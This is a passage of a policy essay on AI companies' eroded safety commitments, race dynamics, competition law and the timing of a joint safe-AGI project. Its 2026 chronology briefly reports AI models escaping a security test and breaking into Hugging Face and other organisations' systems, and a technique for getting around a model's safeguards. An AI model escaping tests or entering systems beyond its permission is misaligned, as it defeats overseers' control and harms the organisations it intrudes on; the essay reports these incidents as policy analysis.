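The military ban did not last either. In February 2025 Hassabis co-wrote a post announcing that Google had removed the prohibitions on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles. In 2026 Google signed a contract with the Pentagon that reportedly has even fewer restrictions than OpenAI's. Turner resigned as a research scientist over the contract and explains why in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. He had sent Hassabis a 25-page counterproposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms, but the senior policy staff never replied.

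Hassabis has defended his general approach, telling his biographer that he had first wanted safeguards that didn't depend on trust, but decided it was more useful to build trust and be involved when safety questions came up. Turner answers that Hassabis won no binding concession on the Pentagon contract, but concedes that he may have prevented something worse. The contract is a good test of whether the 2014 promise still bound anyone, though an imperfect test of whether Hassabis could stop a dangerous training run.

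### OpenAI

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces Altman's May 2015 email to Musk about a "Manhattan Project for AI". Altman thought he could recruit many of the top 50 or so researchers, and he planned to pay them as a start-up would, according to the longer extract in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. A month later he suggested five people to govern the project, including Musk and himself. The Decoder reports that Musk agreed to all his terms.

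The founders wanted to beat Google, and they also feared Hassabis personally. One email to Musk, among the court exhibits listed by The Tech Emails Files, reads: "You are concerned that Demis could create an AGI dictatorship. So do we." In Mallaby's account, Hassabis was angry that Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman had used what they heard as guests at a DeepMind safety meeting.

Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman planned to raise $100 million. Musk thought this would sound hopeless beside Google's spending, so he proposed announcing $1 billion and offered to cover whatever others did not give. According to OpenAI's figures, reported in Fortune (2024), it received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors as a non-profit. The total, roughly $135 million, was about an eighth of the announced sum. In another exhibit, Musk wrote that he did not want to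 fund something that went "in what turns out to be the wrong direction". He later told the company that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

Microsoft invested $13 billion in OpenAI between 2019 and 2023, nearly a hundred times what donors had given. To take such money, OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary under the non-profit's control and capped investors' returns. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* presented the cap as a safeguard, since limiting profits would give the company less reason to release something catastrophic. In 2025 OpenAI converted the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company with a public purpose in its charter, and replaced the capped returns with ordinary shares. The non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation and formally remained in control.

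OpenAI also dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement, as Gioino (2026) reports in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, traces the deletion to 2024, when OpenAI cut the statement to a single sentence about AGI benefiting all of humanity.

Musk sued, arguing that his donations had created a charitable trust and that OpenAI's leaders had breached it by pursuing profit. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* puts those donations at $38 million. In May 2026 the jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge agreed. Michigan Public (2026) notes that the jury therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had abandoned its founding mission.

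OpenAI's defence is that it could not have built AGI on donations, and Musk's own emails support this. In *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), the company still promises to make safe systems and to err on the side of caution when uncertain. It also says it will spend much of the Foundation's money on making society more resilient to AI.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI to build a company that put safety first. According to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* (2023), they argued that safety research could not consist only of theory and papers, so the company had to build advanced models itself. They said they would stay honest by handing control of the board to experts who would not profit much from the company's success.

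Those experts form the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect a majority of the directors. But the prospectus for Anthropic's 2026 flotation showed that the founders had kept a lot of power. They jointly control a single Class F share that always carries 50.1% of the vote, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). The share lasts until about three years after fewer than three founders remain. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he thinks looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety.

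Because the founders control the company, outside shareholders cannot vote to make it go faster, but this control does not prevent the founders themselves from departing from the mission.

Anthropic's explanation of its strategy has changed little. The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* summarises the prospectus's argument that making AI safer requires more capable AI, even though more capable AI is more likely to behave dangerously. The company told investors that its safety measures could slow it down compared with competitors. It is hard to tell how much the company gives up for safety. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety in a sample week in July 2026. One week is weak evidence, but the share is far below the quarter that Petropoulos and colleagues would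 reserve for safety in their European institution.

### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, started Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They told backers that the company would have only one product, a safe superintelligence. With no customers to satisfy, it could protect its research from short-term commercial pressure. Investors put in $1 billion within a few months, and by April 2025 they valued the company, which still had no product to sell, at $32 billion.

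Safe Superintelligence's main safeguard was its business plan, and Sutskever can change it. In a podcast interview in late 2025, he said he might release AI gradually after all, partly because people need to see powerful AI to understand it. He may be right that this is safer. But investors who expected the company to stay out of the market had no promise that it would.

### Whether safety arguments fed the race

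Critics see a pattern in these histories, in which founders offer investors a more careful developer and the existing developers get another competitor. Fear of DeepMind helped motivate Altman and Musk to start OpenAI, dissatisfaction with OpenAI led to Anthropic, and Sutskever left OpenAI to start another company.

A careful company can speed up its competitors even while it holds back. Anthropic had built a chatbot but not released it. According to *Book review*, OpenAI rushed out ChatGPT because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch. ChatGPT was so popular with consumers that companies no longer had reason to move gradually, and Hassabis described the situation to Mallaby as "wartime" five months later.

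The companies reply that staying away from the frontier would have been worse. OpenAI's 2018 charter says the company must be at the cutting edge because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". OpenAI later added that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. According to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025), Amodei hopes Anthropic's size will help him influence the whole industry. Some evidence supports the companies' view. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms when its rivals accepted them, and its staff were able to test automated alignment research on a frontier model.

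Nobody can know how the last decade would have gone without OpenAI or Anthropic. Google was already pursuing AGI in 2015, so the race might still have happened, only later, and perhaps with fewer people involved who worried about safety. The first company to argue that it should be at the frontier therefore had a reasonable case. The argument is weaker for the next company, because several frontier developers already employ safety researchers, and a newcomer would add little expertise but just as much competition.

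Google's ethics board, OpenAI's profit cap and the ban on military work were safeguards that depended on people who later had reasons to give them up. Turner concludes that society needs binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually legislation. An investor asked to fund a safe laboratory should ask who, other than its founders, could enforce its promises in court.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

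OpenAI's charter makes a promise that would be directly relevant to a joint project. It says that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project succeeds within two years.

OpenAI decides whether the other project shares its values, takes safety seriously and is close enough to success. The charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements and gives outsiders no way to enforce the promise. The promise also covers only a rival that is ahead. If OpenAI and Anthropic were level, or if each thought the other careless, neither would have to do anything.

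It isn't clear whether the promise still stands. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, points out that Altman's principles of April 2026 do not mention stepping aside. They say that OpenAI expects to sometimes work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before it goes further. But the 2018 charter was still on OpenAI's website that June. There is no public record of the company ever invoking the clause.

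OpenAI has never announced that it withdrew the promise, so an advocate could fairly ask the company which independent evaluator should judge whether the trigger has been met, and how much computing power OpenAI would then hand over. It would be better still to ask every leading company for the same promise, so that it would bind whichever one fell behind.

### What would bring the companies together

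At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every other large AI company agreed to one. "I think so," he said. He added he had always dreamed of the best minds collaborating on the last steps to AGI in an international equivalent of CERN, with philosophers, social scientists and economists involved. But he thought a pause by one company, one country or even the whole West would be "no use" without at least minimum standards worldwide. *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) quotes the journalist Robert Wright, who observed that this was easy to say because nobody expected the other companies to agree soon.

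Hassabis made a more specific proposal in July. According to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI government oversight*, developers would give a US standards body their new models 30 days before launch. If the body found major risks, the leading laboratories could coordinate a slowdown. The rules would cover frontier models from every country, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The plan would regulate separate companies, which suggests that he considers a CERN for AI out of reach for now.

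Altman said in March 2026 that AGI might be better as a government project. Cassel reports in *Sam Altman wonders* that Altman also thought a close partnership between governments and AI companies was "super important". He spoke soon after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, when many people were discussing how far the government might go to control an AI company. Neither Altman nor Hassabis offered to put his own company into a shared project.

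Both have since supported calls to slow development together. To judge how much this support matters, an advocate needs to know whether a company that agrees to join a slowdown would still want to join after its rivals had done so.

### A game between two companies

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose only companies A and B can build AGI, and it will bring them total profits of 100. Each can join a shared project or stay out. A catastrophe would leave both with nothing. Its probability is 5% if both join, 25% if only one joins and 30% if neither does. The companies expect equal shares of the profits if they make the same choice. If only one stays out, it takes a larger share because it keeps racing while the other slows down.

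The table shows A's expected profit when the company that stays out alone would take 90% of the total, and when it would take 60%.

| Share taken by a lone outsider | A's choice | B joins | B stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Join | 47.5 | 7.5 |
| 90% | Stay out | 67.5 | 35 |
| 60% | Join | 47.5 | 30 |
| 60% | Stay out | 45 | 35 |

For example, if B joins and A stays out with 90% of the profits, A has a 75% chance of receiving 90, an expected value of 67.5.

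When the outsider's share is 90%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A and B each do better by staying out whatever the other does, so both stay out and expect 35 each, although they would expect 47.5 each if both joined the project. At 60%, the game is a trust dilemma, in which A does best by doing the same as B. A should join if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to join. The game changes from one kind to the other at about 63%.

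The two games need different remedies. At 60%, an assurance contract of the kind Brundage suggests is enough, because neither company wants to leave once both have signed. At 90%, each company would sign and then gain 20 by secretly continuing its own work. The project would need inspectors who could catch this and a penalty of more than 20, which is a fifth of all the profits from AGI.

The table includes only the profit lost in a catastrophe. A chief executive who expected to die in one would also count their own death as a loss. If both executives valued that loss at more than 100, each would want to join if the other did, even when an outsider could take 90% of the profits. So convincing executives that the danger is real can change the payoffs without any new law, provided they also believe that the project would reduce the danger.

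Several facts determine which game real companies are playing:

- How fast a company loses customers when it slows down. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, as Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports, so an outsider might take a large share quickly.
- Whether members could detect a secret training run before it produced a lead.
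- Whether the sponsor could keep chips, electricity or government contracts from a company that stayed out.
- How much safer the shared project would be than two separate ones.
- How many other developers could catch up. If a third company or a Chinese laboratory keeps going, A and B may both lose by joining.

Shared ownership makes cooperation somewhat easier. Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI, and Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic, so each company loses something when it takes business from the lab it partly owns.

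Public statements are very weak evidence of the payoffs. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would also announce that it was willing to slow down if everyone did, because it would benefit if its rivals believed it. Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* reports that OpenAI paused some of its training and its work on its next model after its agents attacked Hugging Face. That was a real sacrifice, but OpenAI had caused the emergency that prompted it. Anthropic has committed to independent evaluators without waiting for others, but according to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, it will slow down only if the whole industry does.

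### Competition law

Companies might break American antitrust law by making binding agreements with each other about AI development. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat an agreement between competitors as illegal, whatever its motive, if all it does is limit output. If the agreement is part of a legitimate collaboration, they usually weigh its benefits against its harms. Holland & Knight, an American law firm, warns that a court could see an agreement to slow AI development as a limit on output. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected a safety defence from a society of engineers, which argued that competitive bidding for their services would lead to dangerous work.

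European law carries a similar risk. *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* (Loupia, 2026) cites a case in which the European Commission found that carmakers had agreed not to clean exhaust fumes better than the law required.

Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that plaintiffs sued four leading developers in September 2026 over an alleged agreement to slow down, which the plaintiffs said could harm paying subscribers.

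Amodei has suggested government mediation or a waiver of the competition rules. Officials from both parties doubt that companies need a waiver. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission: "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said the law does not prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse.

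They are probably right about sharing test results or descriptions of dangerous behaviour. In 2014 the same agencies said that properly designed sharing of information about cyberattacks was unlikely to break the law, and they could say something similar about AI. But that precedent covers technical information, not competitors' release dates. Companies also have less guidance than they used to, because in December 2024, as AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel* recounts, the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. In November 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* was still asking its contributors whether a joint slowdown counted as ordinary safety cooperation or needed special protection.

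Companies in a safe AGI project could probably fund a joint safety laboratory without breaking antitrust law if each still set its own development schedule. Their lawyers would worry much more about a promise to stop training frontier models outside the project, which is the part of the plan that prevents a race. If Congress required them to stop by statute, the companies would be obeying a law instead of making a private agreement.

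The Defense Production Act, which officials threatened to use to force terms on Anthropic, may offer another route. It lets the president approve some voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims. Both routes depend on the government, so advocates have to persuade it as well as the companies. A modest first step would be to take a written plan for joint safety research to the Justice Department, whose antitrust chief has promised to meet any frontier laboratory with a concern.

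### Shareholders, prices and secrets

Executives often cite their duty to shareholders, but the law gives them more freedom than this suggests. American courts rarely overrule a board that makes a business decision in good faith. A public benefit corporation such as Anthropic has even more freedom. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) explains that Anthropic must balance shareholders' interests with the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. With 50.1% of the vote, Anthropic's founders could take the company into a shared project even if outside shareholders objected, although those shareholders might sue.

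Companies can resist pressure from shareholders more easily than they can get out of debts and contracts. Since late 2025, Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, which is nearly 13 years of revenue at its rate in the first half of 2026. Cancellable and planned contracts could nearly double that total. The company will have to pay most of the bills whether or not it releases a new model. A sponsor that wanted Anthropic to pause for a year might therefore have to take over some of its contracts, and the project could use the chips for safety research.

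Going public has also made buying Anthropic less realistic. The company listed in November 2026, and the Associated Press put its value after the first day of trading at about $1.75 trillion, enough to pay for a Manhattan-scale project for 14 years. A sponsor could license Anthropic's models or hire it as a contractor for much less. But a high share price reflects investors' hopes of large future profits, and investors would demand more compensation the more a project limited those profits.

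A joint project would also need companies to share the training methods that make their models valuable. If the project broke up, rival engineers would still know those methods. Hassabis's complaint about the DeepMind safety meeting shows how long the resulting resentment can last. Companies could start by sharing safety tests and security measures, as in the first steps of Brundage's plan, and share their training methods only once the project had a permanent legal form.

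### What donors can and cannot pay for

Donors cannot fund a frontier project. The roughly $135 million that OpenAI raised as a non-profit would fund a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project for less than ten hours. Most of the few people rich enough to give more made their fortunes from technology companies, and some, like Musk, own competing laboratories. Donors also cannot protect a data centre from a foreign army or forbid others to train dangerous models.

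Donors can pay for the work that makes a larger request credible. A very rich donor could fund a small safety laboratory, and much smaller sums would pay for independent evaluators, legal advice on competition law, a draft contract between the companies and the polling that nobody has done. LawZero began with donors' money before it approached governments. A donor could also pay researchers to design the project before any minister has to commit to it. The first $10,000 for CERN served much the same purpose.

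Musk gave OpenAI tens of millions of dollars and stopped when he disagreed with its direction, but the company found a much larger investor. Withholding the next payment works only while the recipient has no better offer. A donor who cares about a safeguard should put it in a written agreement, specify who may enforce it, and sue promptly if the recipient breaks the agreement.

Sympathetic investors can disappear as well. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder also gave money to AI safety, was an early backer of Anthropic. In 2024, after FTX collapsed, its administrators sold its stake of about 8% for $884 million, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. The institutional investors who bought it had no obligation to share the founder's views.

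Anthropic's employees may become some of the largest donors to AI safety, because many have pledged shares to charity. Those shares would probably lose much of their value if a safe AGI project stopped the company from selling new models. A charity that depends on the shares would have a financial reason to fund research rather than a project that might halt development. It could reduce this conflict of interest by selling the shares soon after receiving them, before it decides what to fund.

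## Choosing the moment to ask

Governments adopt large new proposals only occasionally, often after something has gone wrong, so an advocate has to recognise such a moment and have a proposal ready. Donors can pay researchers to design the project in any year.

### Kingdon's policy windows

In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain why the US government adopts a few proposals and ignores the rest. He described three "streams" that mostly flow independently of each other. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, summarise them:

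- Problems. Officials can attend to only a few at a time. A disaster may suddenly get their attention, but often won't hold it unless it confirms something they already suspected.
- Proposals. Specialists develop these over years, revising them until they look workable, affordable and acceptable to politicians and the public.
- Politics. People in power need a reason and an opportunity to act. An election or a change in the public mood can supply both.

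A policy window is a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and willing politicians coincide. Most windows close before anyone has used them. Attention fades before anyone can write a workable plan, so successful advocates usually have one ready and wait for a problem they can attach it to. Kingdon's account also suggests that officials may keep paying attention to a problem only if they know a solution exists. An advocate who warns ministers about AGI without proposing a solution may therefore lose their interest.

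The theory is loose enough to fit almost any outcome after the fact. In *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, Cairney (2017) complains that most scholars apply it superficially, without connecting its concepts to their results. The theory is more useful as a checklist than for predicting when a window will open.

In a January 2026 note for Forethought, MacAskill makes a similar argument for planning early. He only tentatively favours a joint project, but he is more confident that people should work out the best version of one in advance, in case an event suddenly changes political sentiment. He describes the note as closer to work in progress and says he does not currently plan to take the research further.

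### What happened in 2026

On 7 April Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic limited access to about fifty organisations so they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools.

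In May the Commerce Department's AI testing centre agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. Axios called this a sharp change for a White House that had wanted rapid innovation without guardrails (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). Mythos was probably not the only cause, since the agreements also fulfilled a pledge from July 2025 (Insurance Journal, *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models*, 2026).

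President Trump was due to sign a broad executive order on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from David Sacks and technology executives. The version he signed on 2 June asked some companies to let the government review frontier models for 30 days before release, but they could refuse (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

Ten days later the government used export controls to bar all foreigners from Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company shut both models down for everyone. Officials had apparently learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. The government lifted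 the controls at the end of June. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to give officials its frontier models before release and to help develop an industry-wide scale for rating ways around safeguards.

In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a security test and broken into Hugging Face. This led Anthropic to review its own tests, and it found that its models had entered the systems of three organisations (Mondaq, 2026). On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research.

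In June, Amodei called for a federal agency that could block unsafe models, similar to the one that regulates aviation, according to TechCentral. In September he called for a joint slowdown. In a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he outlined a law that would let the government block risky training runs, but he opposed a general pause.

Legislators in Britain and the United States proposed going further. In September Alex Sobel MP introduced the bill that ControlAI had drafted, which defines superintelligence as a system able to seriously damage national security by neutralising or evading human authorities. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent American ban on superintelligence and a pause on the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison. The Los Angeles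 Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* described the bill as unlikely to pass. The British government rejected a separate proposal for emergency powers to shut down AI systems.

On 22 September, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, asked for mandatory testing before release and suggested a new international body to check compliance. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU* that the United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India did not sign.

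A week later Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*, the signatories agreed that over time it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding". Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks treated the matter as settled.

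In November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. Some of those voters may have been thinking about data centres near their homes, not about losing control of AI. Members of both parties formed an AI safety caucus in the House, which plans to investigate incidents quickly and advise Congress on how to respond.

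| Event | What followed | Type of result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos disclosure, April | Agreements with three more companies; a 30-day review that companies may refuse | Testing |
| Fable 5 shutdown, June | Anthropic's promises of early access and common standards | Voluntary promises |
| Hugging Face break-in, July | Questions from Congress; Anthropic's review of its own tests | Oversight |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July | Detailed policy proposals from think tanks | Proposed oversight |
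| Amodei's proposals, June to November | No law yet | Proposed oversight |
| British and US bills, September | No law yet | Proposed bans |
| 21-country statement, September | A request to companies and UN members | Proposed testing and oversight |
| White House accord, September | Controls and audits at six companies | Voluntary promises |
| Elections, November | Plans for hearings and new bills | Oversight |

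None of these events led a government to pay for a safe AGI project. The nearest exception that year was the public money for LawZero. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos and gave $4 million to open-source security groups, but that was private money for repairing software.

### Why governments chose oversight and restraint

Advocates of a project had written plans. Belfield had described his partnership, Petropoulos and colleagues had published their European blueprint, and MacAskill had drafted a treaty. But the advocates of restraint were further ahead. Scher and colleagues had published the full text of an international agreement with detailed commentary in November 2025, and ControlAI had a bill, an MP to introduce it and more than a hundred parliamentary supporters. The project plans had been through much less of the revision that Kingdon describes, and a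 finance minister would still have found them unaffordable or incomplete.

Europe offers the best evidence that advocates can waste an opportunity by not having a plan ready. Ursula von der Leyen's new commissioners took office in 2024 with instructions to pursue a "CERN for AI", but the Centre for Future Generations described it as a concept in search of detailed recommendations. Its researchers Pataki, Reddel and Juijn warned that the steps taken in the following months could "make or break" the project. The full blueprint did not come out until the next year.

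Legislators can move faster when they already have a text. Lau and colleagues describe how, after a November 2026 scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive and the company's sales to China, members of Congress took language from four existing bills on chip exports and tried to add it to the annual defence bill within weeks. The leaders of both parties in the House supported adding restrictions. Nobody had a comparable clause ready for an AGI project after the attack on Hugging Face.

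But when officials saw AI systems find security flaws and escape from tests in 2026, they asked who was checking the companies. Testing and audits are an obvious response to that concern. The case for the government building a more powerful system itself requires several more steps, and some of the people who were most alarmed, such as Sanders, wanted nobody to build one.

It is harder to show that governments distrusted the idea of building AI. The 21 countries that signed included Canada and Australia, and the European Commission signed too. Together they resemble the coalition that Leicht wants to see build frontier AI. The UK and Japan, which he expected to stay out, did not sign. Canada, Australia, Germany and the Netherlands are also founding members in MacAskill's plan. These governments could evidently agree on something without Washington, but they asked for inspection rather than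 proposing to build AI together. That may reflect distrust, or only that a laboratory costs billions more than a statement.

In Washington, the companies' influence is probably the best explanation. Technology executives reportedly helped to weaken the executive order even though it was already voluntary. Hassabis spent months briefing the administration, European officials and the heads of other laboratories before he published his plan for a standards body in July. TechCentral reports that the chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed it within a day. He had a proposal ready just after a crisis, as Kingdon would advise, and it left the companies in charge of development.

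The administration had little wish to take over that work. Sriram Krishnan, its senior AI adviser until the end of June, said there would "not be an FDA for AI", meaning no agency that approves models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. If the government refuses to license models, it is unlikely to merge the companies that make them. Officials also learned from the Fable shutdown that they could stop a product with a letter, which may have made a public project seem unnecessary. But that power is limited, because the order did not prevent Anthropic's American staff from training the next model.

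A better plan would therefore probably not have won US government support for a project in 2026, but it might have changed what European governments and the middle powers asked for.

### Too early or too late

An advocate who asks early will meet people who don't believe in AGI and so have no reason to accept the sacrifices a project requires. By the time they believe in it, the project will cost more. MacAskill estimates that the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and he doubts that governments could easily put that much into a single project. Companies will also be harder to persuade. Anthropic's valuation rose by roughly 80% between May 2026 and its first day of trading in November, while officials were becoming more worried about AI.

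An advocate can ask for different parts of a project at different times, since there may be no good moment to ask for everything at once. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues look for measures that cost little or bring clear benefits even if automated AI research turns out not to be dangerous. These include technology for verifying what other countries' developers are doing and more expertise inside government, both of which a later project would need. A sceptical minister can approve these measures now, while a request to build AGI would have to wait until more people believed it was close.

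### Project delays and AGI forecasts

The Manhattan Project and CERN give a rough idea of how long a request takes to become a working project. The Manhattan Project was fully approved 3.4 years after Einstein's letter and tested the first bomb 2.6 years later, a total of 6.0 years. Governments ratified CERN 4.8 years after it was first publicly proposed, and its first accelerator ran 2.8 years later, a total of 7.6 years.

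Forecasts of AI progress differ much more. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, gives the end of 2028 as his median date for AI research to become fully automated, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. His group's latest scenario assumes that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if governments did nothing. The even-odds date in the 2023 survey of experts was 2047. These are different milestones, but a safe AGI project would ideally be working before any of them.

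If an advocate makes the request in January 2027, 2 years remain until the end of 2028, 4 until the end of 2030 and 20 until the start of 2047. The margin for each date is the time remaining minus the project's delay. At the Manhattan Project's pace, the margin for 2028 is 2 − 6.0, so the project would be 4 years late.

| Pace | Years needed | End of 2028 | End of 2030 | Start of 2047 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
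| CERN, from first request | 7.6 | 5.6 late | 3.6 late | 12.4 early |
| Manhattan, from first request | 6.0 | 4.0 late | 2.0 late | 14.0 early |
| CERN, from approval | 2.8 | 0.8 late | 1.2 early | 17.2 early |
| Manhattan, from approval | 2.6 | 0.6 late | 1.4 early | 17.4 early |

Persuasion and negotiation took more than half the time in both cases. Preparing a plan can shorten that part, which could be enough to get the project ready by a 2030 deadline. At these speeds, the project would be slightly late for a 2028 deadline even if a sponsor agreed immediately.

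Two precedents are not enough for a forecast. An AGI project could go faster by hiring existing companies and using their data centres, and EuroHPC started within a year. But an AGI project could also go more slowly. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that a national project built from today's supply chain might contain components that China has secretly compromised, and that moving production to the United States would take years.

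The 2023 survey is also out of date, because AI has progressed very quickly since then. Hassabis said in July 2026 that AGI was "probably only a few short years away". Kokotajlo's date is a median, so even he gives about a 50% chance that AGI will arrive later. An advocate who takes the early dates seriously would do better to ask the government to direct existing companies, or to ask for a slowdown first and a project later, than to ask for a new laboratory that opens in 2033.

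### The case against using a crisis

A frightened government may agree to a project quickly and design it badly. The Fable shutdown is a small example of what can go wrong. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 on a Friday evening, without details of the security concern. TechCentral reports that officials had stretched rules for physical goods to cover an online service, and that Anthropic said the later negotiations had no protocol or playbook. The R Street Institute, a think tank, warned that the government could now use the same tool against any company that became inconvenient.

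The stakes would be considerably higher if a government rushed to nationalise the leading companies after a disaster. It would get their model weights, chips and some of their staff, though many researchers might leave. These would not automatically come with a rule for when to pause, independent reviewers or a vote for allies, and officials with a new monopoly might see little reason to add them.

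Belfield doubts that nationalisation will happen, but a commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of its scenario thought it much more plausible. The commenter argued that in an election dominated by AI, candidates would compete to offer the most dramatic solution, and taking over unpopular companies would appeal more than a complicated treaty. Politicians responded to the incidents of 2026 with proposals that would have seemed extreme a year earlier, so the possibility deserves some planning.

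Fist and colleagues worry that a backlash against AI will produce poorly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centres. They also want to avoid any new regulatory system that could concentrate power in a few companies. A project that gave one contractor a monopoly would conflict with that aim, even if its mandate were careful.

Refusing to plan would not prevent a crisis, though, and officials without a good plan will use a bad one. An advocate who publishes a plan early, when opponents have time to find its faults, can prepare for a crisis without exploiting it. The plan can also limit the damage from hasty mistakes by making its measures temporary. MacAskill's draft treaty sets up only an interim arrangement, which members must replace within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. A project that a government approves in an emergency should probably expire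 much sooner, perhaps after a year, unless the legislature renews it.

### Plan A

The best-developed example of a plan written in advance is *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project released in July 2026. The group was already well known for *AI 2027*, which described how a race to superintelligence could end in disaster. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*. *AI 2040* presents "Plan A", in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, as a recommendation rather than a prediction.

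Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the scenario, explains the steps:

1. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and track down the existing ones. The planners think they could find 98.5%.
2. They move the chips to data centres that both sides can inspect, using monitoring technology that would take one or two years to develop.
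3. In the early 2030s companies train better models under a limit on capability, which both countries raise at the same rate.
4. In the mid-2030s they pause when AI is about as capable as the most brilliant people. They keep these systems confined and use them to work on alignment.
5. They hand some powers, such as control of nuclear weapons, to AI only when they are very sure that it is aligned, and build superintelligence after that.

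The hidden 1.5% of chips sets one limit on how long the delay can last. The planners calculate that a country using these chips in secret would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion. The planners also do not want to wait fifty years, because agreements between rivals tend to collapse eventually.

Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* calls Plan A an arms control deal. It is not a safe AGI project as defined here, because companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba would keep competing and selling their models. The plan is still meant to provide what MacAskill wants from a monopoly, which is time to use capable AI for safety research before going further. That time would come from inspection and a shared limit, so neither government would have to buy the companies or choose one to build AGI.

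The plan's political assumptions are its weakest part. The planners assumed that America would make only good choices, while other countries would cheat when it suited them. Semafor compared the result to a fairy tale in which leaders set aside politics and greed. Kokotajlo answered that he was aiming for careful analysis rather than persuasion, and hoped others would turn it into something more compelling. He told Axios that it was still worth recommending what would actually be good, even if the audience probably would not listen.

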